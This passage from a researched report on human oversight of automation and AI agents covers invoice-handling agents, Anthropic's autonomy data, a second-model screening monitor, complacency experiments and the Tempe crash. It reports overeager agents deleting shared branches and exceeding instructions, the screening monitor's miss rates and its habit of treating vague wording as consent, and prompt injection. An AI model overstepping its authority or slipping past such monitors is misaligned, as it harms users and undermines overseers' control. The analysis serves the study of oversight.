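| Frozen, but its stored memory changes | Unclear if the system writes to the memory itself; otherwise probably not covered | Covered |
| Frozen, but its surroundings change | Not covered | Covered |

The casting camera falls outside both readings as long as it only checks quality, because it does not protect anyone from injury. In July 2026, the EU clarified what a safety function is under the AI Act and likewise excluded quality control unrelated to safety.

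The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it needs a boundary. A detector that retrains itself every night and installs the new version untested is technically a series of frozen models, yet it poses almost the same problem as one that learns continuously. The same is true of a detector that adds its own pictures to its reference library. A sensible boundary would depend on whether a person tests each change before it takes effect, rather than on whether the model's values stay fixed during a shift.

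## Software agents that carry out office work

A software agent can do new things even when its underlying model no longer changes, because it works out its steps separately for each task. It may correct one invoice in four steps and the next in eleven, with different tools. One of the few large studies of how much freedom people give agents at work is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models.

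### Correcting an invoice

A conventional office program follows a workflow fixed in advance. For example, it might compare each incoming invoice with the order, post the invoice if the amounts match, and forward it to a clerk if they don't. It may use machine learning to read the scanned page, but it can only post the invoice or forward it.

An agent works in a cycle. It reads the goal, plans what to do, calls a tool, reads the result, and plans again using that result. A tool is any function that another program carries out at the agent's request, such as searching a ledger or sending an e-mail. The cycle ends when the agent concludes that it has reached the goal, when it stops to ask a question, or when a person interrupts it.

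Suppose a customer complains that a wholesaler's March invoice charged for freight twice. The invoice totals €1,240, with €1,000 for goods and two freight charges of €120 each. A clerk passes the complaint to an agent and asks it to correct the invoice.

| Step | What the agent does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Reads the clerk's request and the customer's e-mail | Make the request more exact, for example by adding the invoice number |
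| 2. Plan | Proposes to find the invoice, check the delivery and issue a credit | Approve, change or reject the plan |
| 3. Search | Finds two March invoices and opens the one with two freight charges | Watch; there is nothing to undo |
| 4. Check | Finds a single delivery in the transport records | Watch; there is nothing to undo |
| 5. Draft | Prepares a credit note for €120 | Approve the amount or delete the draft |
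| 6. Post | Enters the credit in the ledger | Approve it beforehand or reverse it afterwards |
| 7. Notify | E-mails the credit note to the customer | Approve it beforehand; nobody can undo it afterwards |

If the transport records at step 4 showed two deliveries, both charges would be correct. The agent could then drop the credit and draft an explanation for the customer, even if nobody had written a rule for that case. This flexibility allows more autonomy because the agent can complete many steps, including unexpected ones, before it needs a person.

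The agent can also do more than a fixed workflow, because its tools allow much more than one task requires. Its write access to the ledger may cover every customer. If the agent noticed the same mistake on 30 other invoices, it could credit all of them, €3,600 in total, even though the clerk had asked about only one. A fixed workflow could do this only if a programmer had built it in. Anthropic warns that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what users want and act on the misreading.

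Mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. If an agent opens the wrong March invoice, it can do everything after that correctly and still credit the wrong invoice. If each step in a seven-step task is right 98% of the time and no later step corrects an earlier mistake, the whole task comes out right only about 87% of the time.

Approving all seven steps might take the clerk as long as correcting the invoice. Approval is most useful at the planning step, which influences every later step, and before the posting and the e-mail, which have effects outside the agent's workspace.

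Agents differ in how much they let users intervene during a task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, graded them by the user's role, from directing the work to only observing it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude typically carried out one set of actions and then waited for the next message. Agents that operate a web browser ran with much less user involvement, and two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started. Only 5 of the 30 agents had a "watch mode" for following critical actions as they happened.

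### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's study covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands, and whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other firms' software uses Claude. The API data cover thousands of customers but show each action in isolation. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the records, so they had Claude classify them and checked its classifications against internal data where possible.

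Researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger tasks. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was growing fast.

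As users gained experience, they more often chose full auto-approval, in which the agent never waits for permission. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. The model itself judges when to ask, without a written threshold. Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

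For the API sample, Claude's classifications suggest that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way, though not necessarily to approve the action. The 73% is an upper limit on the involvement visible in the data, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, for example when an agent was analysing a user's message with nobody steering it. However, customers may have reviewed some results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest work (87%).

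Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. At that rate, an agent that made 125 calls a day would take an average of one irreversible action a day. Anthropic counts an e-mail to a customer as irreversible, so every completed run of the invoice task would include at least one such action.

The average comes largely from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. No other field exceeded a few per cent. Sampling by tool call also gives long programming jobs more weight than short office ones. Scores for the office tasks vary a good deal. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated automatic meeting reminders and monitoring e-mail for urgent messages at about 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. It rated retrieving patients' medical records at 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Such scores are useful mainly for comparing tasks,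 and they cover only one provider's customers.

### Does auto-approval mean less oversight?

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this interpretation, because users who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less.

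However, many interruptions are not checks on the agent's judgement. Users gave missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just reflect people changing a setting they disliked.

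The averages also don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. Suppose 40 of 100 experienced users auto-approve everything and never look at the screen, while the other 60 approve by hand and interrupt 15% of turns. If all 100 have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is 9%, as in the study, even though 40 users exercise no oversight.

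*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, provides a partial independent check on Anthropic's findings. Its longest Claude Code turns were similar in length, with a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. But the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2%, whereas Anthropic found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted. Users corrected the agent more often after a turn had ended than during it. In office work, a correction after the turn can still fix a draft credit note, but it comes too late to stop an e-mail to the customer.

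Requiring a person to approve each of an agent's actions may not provide much of a check. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most requests are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose.

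These results suggest that auto-approval gives up less protection than it seems to. Whether watching the agent is a good replacement depends on how quickly a person can notice a mistake. A programmer can test code by running it, but Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take much more effort. For example, to notice that a credit note is for the wrong invoice, somebody has to compare it with the order.

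### Agents that go too far

Agents repeatedly exceeded their instructions in 2026. The best-known cases were hacking incidents. Anthropic's chief executive responded by calling for a voluntary slowdown in developing the most advanced models, according to The Indian Express (*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several less dramatic cases from everyday work, taken from the company's internal log. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. This can happen when a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and means only the copies on their own computer, but the agent thinks the request includes the shared copies. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, because the agent is trying to help but does more than the user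 would approve.

Anthropic responded by having a second model screen the agent's actions, with instructions that a vague request does not authorise a mass deletion. It introduced this screening, called auto mode, as an option in March 2026, and in August made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other apps would follow the next week, extending the screening beyond programming.

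### A second model in place of the approver

Actions that only read information, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without screening. Most other actions go to the second model for screening. It sees the user's messages and the action the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanations, so these cannot persuade it to approve a bad action. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

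In Anthropic's tests, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions sampled from the work of the company's employees. It missed nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%), a small enough sample that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

In most of the misses the engineers examined, the screening model had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In the wholesaler's case, the model could take "sort out the freight problem" as permission to credit all 31 invoices.

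Suppose an office's agents take 10,000 actions a week, and ten of those actions go beyond what anyone wanted. At the published rates for ordinary and overeager actions, the screening would stop about eight of the ten. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, though each may require only a retry.

Anthropic also ran the screening on the commands from the experiment with paid testers. The screening blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers had refused only six of the commands it allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the total stopped to just 943. But these commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% is a poor guide to how often the screening would block ambiguous ones.

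The screening also had better results in actual use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with screening. Users were not randomly assigned to a method, so differences in their work may account for part of the gap.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that screening is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as an e-mail or a web page. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested 720 such attacks on Anthropic's latest models with screening on, and none succeeded, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a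 harmful software package whose installation instructions look routine, and doubts that any version of the screening could catch it.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with deliberately vague instructions in which the miss rate was 81%, far above Anthropic's figure of 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

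Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. The wholesaler could do this by letting the agent read the ledger and draft credit notes but not post them. If the agent then drafted all 31 credits by mistake, the clerk would only have to delete 30 drafts.

### What agents can do and what people let them do

Anthropic argues that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Its employees' experience offers some support. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

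Testing the claim more widely requires a measure of capability. The best-known one comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR estimates the time horizon by having people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to the models' success rates.

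In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Shorter estimates were also uncertain. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The tests contained too few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit.

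METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

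The 16-hour horizon is how long a person would need, while the 45-minute turn is how long the agent ran, so the two figures are not directly comparable. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent worked ten times as fast as a person, a 45-minute turn would cover seven and a half hours of human work, and the horizon would be about twice as long as the turn instead of over 20 times as long.

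A 50% success rate is also too low for unattended work, as Marcus emphasises in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. If half of an agent's credit notes were wrong, the clerk would have to check all of them. However, success is often uneven across tasks. METR found that, on tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An office could benefit from such an agent if it tested which kinds of task the agent completes reliably.

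METR's tasks have clear instructions, most are scored automatically, and the people who attempt them know little about the project beforehand. An invoice dispute, by contrast, may depend on a discount that a salesperson agreed by telephone. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening.

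Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Managers therefore can't reliably infer from past growth when an agent will be able to handle a longer job.

Some overhang probably exists for well-defined tasks whose results are easy to check, as in much of programming. The evidence is much weaker for office work that depends on context or judgement. A trial on a few hundred invoices that clerks have already corrected would guide the wholesaler better than any published horizon.

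### What workers want from agents

How much autonomy an agent should have also depends on the people who work with it. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of workers' preferences. Shao and colleagues used a five-level scale, from full automation to essential human control, to study preferences across 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Preferences varied with the task and the worker, so one setting for a whole company is unlikely to suit everyone. Woodruff and colleagues held workshops with 54 knowledge workers in seven industries. Participants often expected generative AI to do menial work under human review, but they worried about losing skills and about work becoming dehumanised.

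Lee and her co-authors wanted to know what happens once a system is in place. They interviewed 16 workers in the United States who had used one for at least three months, and found that the workers' needs depended on the role it played:

| Role of the system | Example | Who decides | What workers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Flags a possible abnormality on a scan | The doctor | Ways to verify the suggestion |
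| Arbiter | Approves or denies a loan | The system | Reasons and alternatives they can give the customer |
| Manager | Assigns shifts | The system, or a person expected to follow it | Ways to inspect, question and discuss its patterns over time |

The researchers' main concern is what they call accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain answerable for decisions the system made. A bank employee may have to explain a refusal without knowing the reason or being able to change it. More detailed explanations would not be enough if the employee still had no alternative to offer.

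Sixteen interviews can reveal such problems but not how common they are. The study also included systems that follow written rules, and its examples are mostly specialised programs for lending, scheduling or diagnosis, not general software agents. The roles still apply to agents, because they depend on who decides and who has to answer for the result.

An agent can change roles within a task. It is an assistant when it drafts the €120 credit and the clerk decides whether to send it. If it finds two deliveries and rejects the complaint on its own, it becomes an arbiter, and the clerk has to answer the customer's angry phone call. The clerk then needs access to the transport record the agent relied on and the authority to issue the credit if that record is wrong.

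## Whether people can oversee a system that rarely errs

To overturn a wrongly rejected complaint, the wholesaler's clerk also needs some reason to doubt the agent. If the agent is wrong about one complaint in ten, the clerk soon learns to check its decisions. But months may pass without a mistake if it is wrong about only one in 500, and the clerk then has little reason to check and little practice at correcting mistakes.

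### What effective oversight requires

Human oversight is effective if the person responsible would stop or correct a wrong decision before it does harm. This takes information, competence, time, authority and willingness to act. Take an inspector who supervises the camera that looks for cracks in castings:

| Condition | What it means on the casting line | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The inspector sees the casting as well as the camera's verdict | The screen shows only "accept" or "reject" |
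| Competence | The inspector can recognise a crack | The inspector has never examined castings by hand |
| Time | The inspector can hold a casting back before packing | The belt carries it away after two seconds |
| Authority | The inspector may overrule the camera or stop the line | Every stop needs a manager's approval |
| Willingness | The inspector stops the line even if a delivery will be late | The company counts stops against the inspector |

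Improving one condition does not make up for the lack of another. A better display does not help an inspector who has two seconds to check each casting. At Yokkaichi, operators had a way to switch off the plant controller, but some phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to.

A person in the loop approves each of the system's decisions before it takes effect, while a person on the loop watches decisions take effect and steps in when needed. Someone else, usually a manager, decides whether the company uses the system at all.

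Inattention affects each kind of oversight differently. An inspector who has to approve every casting can press the button without looking. If the inspector only watches the belt, a moment's inattention can let a cracked casting through. The manager can't correct the decision on any particular casting, but doesn't have to stay constantly alert. Regular rechecks of accepted castings can give the manager a reason to withdraw the camera, however closely anyone was watching the belt.

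### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work harder. She was writing mainly about process plants, with examples from flight decks, where people watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Her argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, mainly watching the controls and taking over in abnormal conditions.
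2. Taking over requires manual skill and an understanding of the process, and people lose both without practice.
3. It also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to form.
4. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal running.
5. Watching does not keep them prepared, because nobody can pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

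Automation takes over the routine work that used to prepare operators for the rare, hard cases they still have to handle. The more reliable the controls are, the longer operators go without practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge supports the second premise with studies of operators moving a process to a new setting. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process moved smoothly, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. An operator who has spent a year only watching may have become inexperienced again. When the reading swings, that operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large. On the third premise, Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator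 responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

The first premise describes a design choice, and Bainbridge's argument is much weaker where a machine can safely stop and wait. The sawmill's software stops the line when its assessment of a board is uncertain, so the operator can take as long as needed to decide. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Her argument applies most fully to processes that have to keep going, such as flying an aircraft.

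The loss of skill may also take years to appear. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. People who joined the Yokkaichi plant after the controller took over may never have adjusted the column's two valves themselves for a whole shift. Four good years with the controller are not evidence of how they would cope without it.

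Bainbridge also argues that companies set "an impossible task" when they install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow the calculations at the computer's speed, and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the person should use to judge them.

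In many jobs, recognising a bad result can be easier than making a good decision. An operator who could not have found the best valve settings can still see that the butadiene is out of specification. Bainbridge's argument that people cannot judge the decisions of a system that outperforms them holds better where the result stays hidden. A loan officer who approves a system's refusals, for example, never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

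### What machine learning changes

Bainbridge writes that if people have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a speed they can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Engineers can often meet this condition with written rules, but usually not with a trained network.

Learned components also make mistakes where people do not expect them. A supervisor who has worked with human inspectors knows where to look for errors, because inspectors miss faint cracks and get careless towards the end of a shift. The casting camera might find a faint crack at five in the morning and miss a wide one at noon because of the angle of the light. A reviewer who spends extra time on the castings that look difficult would then be checking the wrong ones.

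A learned controller may also hide faults in the equipment. Bainbridge notes that automatic control can mask a developing failure by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. If one of two valves begins to stick, a controller with a flexible policy may use the other to hold the level steady for some time. She recommends that automatic systems "fail obviously", which is difficult to arrange when nobody can list the ways a system might fail.

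Language models produce fluent explanations for their answers, but these are further output, not a record of how the model reached the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident wording makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Experiments on complacency

Researchers use "complacency" to mean the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly while it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. They had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions.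 They were also supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant in one condition, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in another.

After about 20 minutes, people in the constant condition were substantially worse at noticing what the routine had missed. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was.

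The drop occurred when reliability was constant, whether high or low, so this experiment doesn't establish that people stop watching because a system is good. They may stop because it behaves the same way for a while. Participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do, which suggests that their manual tasks drew attention away from the automated one, as answering the telephone might for a depot supervisor watching the sorter. Bainbridge's half-hour limit implies that a person with no other duties would eventually do badly too, but half-hour sessions are too short to test that. In other flight simulations, realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, and they got worse as they gained experience with the system.

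How much of the work a system takes over also matters. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that people perform worse when a system fails if its degree of automation (DOA) is higher. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation is higher when a system does more of a task or takes over a later part of it, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

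For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (perfect agreement). The average was 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, and −0.34 for performance after it failed and people had to do the task by hand. More automation therefore tended to improve performance until the automation failed, and to worsen it afterwards.

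The team found the sharpest contrast in six experiments that compared systems that only inform people with systems that also choose the action. The averages were 0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that a maintenance planner would be better prepared for a model's failure if the model only reported a pump's vibration than if it also decided when to stop the pump. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure how people coped after a breakdown.

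Most of the participants in the pooled experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support did not make them worse at handling a failure, and by one measure it improved their awareness of the situation. In a related exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so results from simple tasks may not carry over.

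Wickens and his co-authors reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck while the support system kept working, and a working system might well help people deal with a stuck valve. They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and that operators did rate it harder to stay involved as automation increased. The objection about the valve is sound, and it means the simulator study leaves the lumberjack effect largely untested. However, it does not supply the missing evidence from experienced staff, and Wickens and his colleagues accept that the effect's importance in real workplaces is still an open question.

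### Professionals who review AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it adequately. The clearest demonstration described in *Augmentation or erosion?* is an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

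In one experiment, when an AI tool's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%. The wrong suggestions misled these radiologists even though they had the image, the training and the authority to disagree. However, the experimenters had invented the tool and chosen its mistakes, so the figures don't predict how often a real tool would mislead anyone.

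A more recent experiment had a less discouraging result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with images and asked them to write down a diagnosis for each. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

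| Form of AI output | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

For the list, the last column shows how often radiologists gave the top diagnosis when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning followed more than 90% of the right diagnoses and only 30% of the wrong ones, so they could often tell the two apart.

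The explanations may not have caused the whole improvement. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical model adjusted for this difference, but it had no significant effect in the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong. The researchers caution that this comparison leaves out the cases in which AI support made more difference. Radiologists were also no less likely to follow a wrong answer when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came as a plain diagnosis.

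The AI alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists. With step-by-step reasoning, it was right in 16 of the 20 cases. At the reported rates, a typical radiologist rejected about three of its four wrong diagnoses and about one of the 16 right ones. The radiologist still got fewer than 16 cases right, and so must have replaced most of the rejected wrong diagnoses with other wrong ones. A reviewer can therefore recognise a mistake without being able to correct it, and a company that counts only how often its reviewers overrule the system will overestimate their contribution.

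Other results on explanations are less favourable. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the gains, and additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. An explanation therefore probably helps most when it gives the reviewer something to check, such as a feature that should be visible in a scan.

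The best recent result for human oversight comes from a randomised trial in cardiology. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5% of responses from a language model called AMIE. The cardiologists usually noticed them, and assessments made with both AMIE and a cardiologist had fewer errors overall. They often described the hallucinations as mild. In one, AMIE assumed the patient's sex, and in another it mentioned a heart feature that the scan report did not state. A doctor with the records at hand can check such things in seconds. The 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists reported, so it may leave out some they overlooked.

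None of these reviewers worked with a system that rarely errs. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in at least 20% of GPT-4's single diagnoses, and AMIE's reported error rate was about one response in 15. Studying rare errors takes many cases. If GPT-4 had been wrong in 0.5% of cases, the 77 radiologists who used it would have seen about eight wrong diagnoses among 1,540, too few to compare three forms of output.

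### Fewer errors and weaker checks

Suppose an insurer's system decides 10,000 claims a month, and a reviewer reads every decision before it goes out. If the insurer replaces the system with one that makes far fewer mistakes, the reviewer will seldom find an error and may catch a smaller share of those that occur.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 (5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
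| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 50 (0.5%) | 35 (0.35%) |
| Decisions read for each error caught | 22 | 667 |

Customers receive fewer wrong decisions than before, although each error the new system makes is much more likely to reach them. Without a reviewer, the new system would send out 50 wrong decisions, as many as the old system did with a very good reviewer. If reading a decision costs €0.50, the insurer used to pay about €11 for each error caught and now pays about €333. It might reasonably stop reviewing every claim and spend the money on checking a sample carefully.

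The conclusion changes if a few errors are much worse than the rest. Suppose that ten of the old system's 500 errors were severe, such as refusing to pay for urgent treatment, and that five of the new system's 50 are. If the reviewer catches severe errors at the same rate as others, an average of one a month got through with the old system and 3.5 do with the new one. With ordinary errors at €20 each, the new system saves €350 a month on those but lets through 2.5 more severe ones, so it costs more overall if a severe error costs more than €140.

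The insurer can accept the trade if the remaining errors do little harm, are easy to reverse and are unrelated to one another. It should not rely on the totals if a single error can injure someone or if the errors are concentrated. A frozen model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the 35 wrong decisions might all affect customers with the same illness, month after month.

The assumed catch rate of 30% is not especially pessimistic. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught less than 30% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions.

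### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

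| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian; it classified her at first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not avoid it within its braking limits |
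| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer; the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour |

The failure began in perception, which learned components commonly handle in self-driving vehicles. The system tracked the pedestrian the whole time but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. It was also designed not to use emergency braking just to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid. That was left to the operator, who by then had about a second to act.

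Most of the conditions for effective oversight were present. Street lights lit the road, and taking over was the operator's job. The NTSB found that her experience and knowledge of the system played no part in the crash, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. The case bears on Bainbridge's claim that people are poor at watching for rare events, but it is therefore no evidence for her premise about lost skill. The operator had put her phone by the console at the start and looked away for long periods throughout the 19 minutes of automated driving, so this is not a simple case of attention fading after half an hour.

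The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving. The company could check recordings of its operators but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

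The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If so, a company that puts one person in front of an automated system on a repeated test route has to expect it. Blaming the operator alone would leave the next one in the same position. None of this excuses watching television at the wheel, but Uber's plan relied on a kind of attention that Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier as humanly impossible.

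Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is the company's own estimate for one known situation, and it is little evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

### Remedies and their evidence

Studies of when attention declines suggest rotating the person on watch every 20 to 30 minutes, although this is an inference and not the result of a trial of rotation. Rotation suits work in which each case stands alone, such as checking parcel photographs. In a chemical plant it conflicts with Bainbridge's third premise, because an operator who needs 15 to 30 minutes to form a picture of the process would be replaced at about the time the picture was complete.

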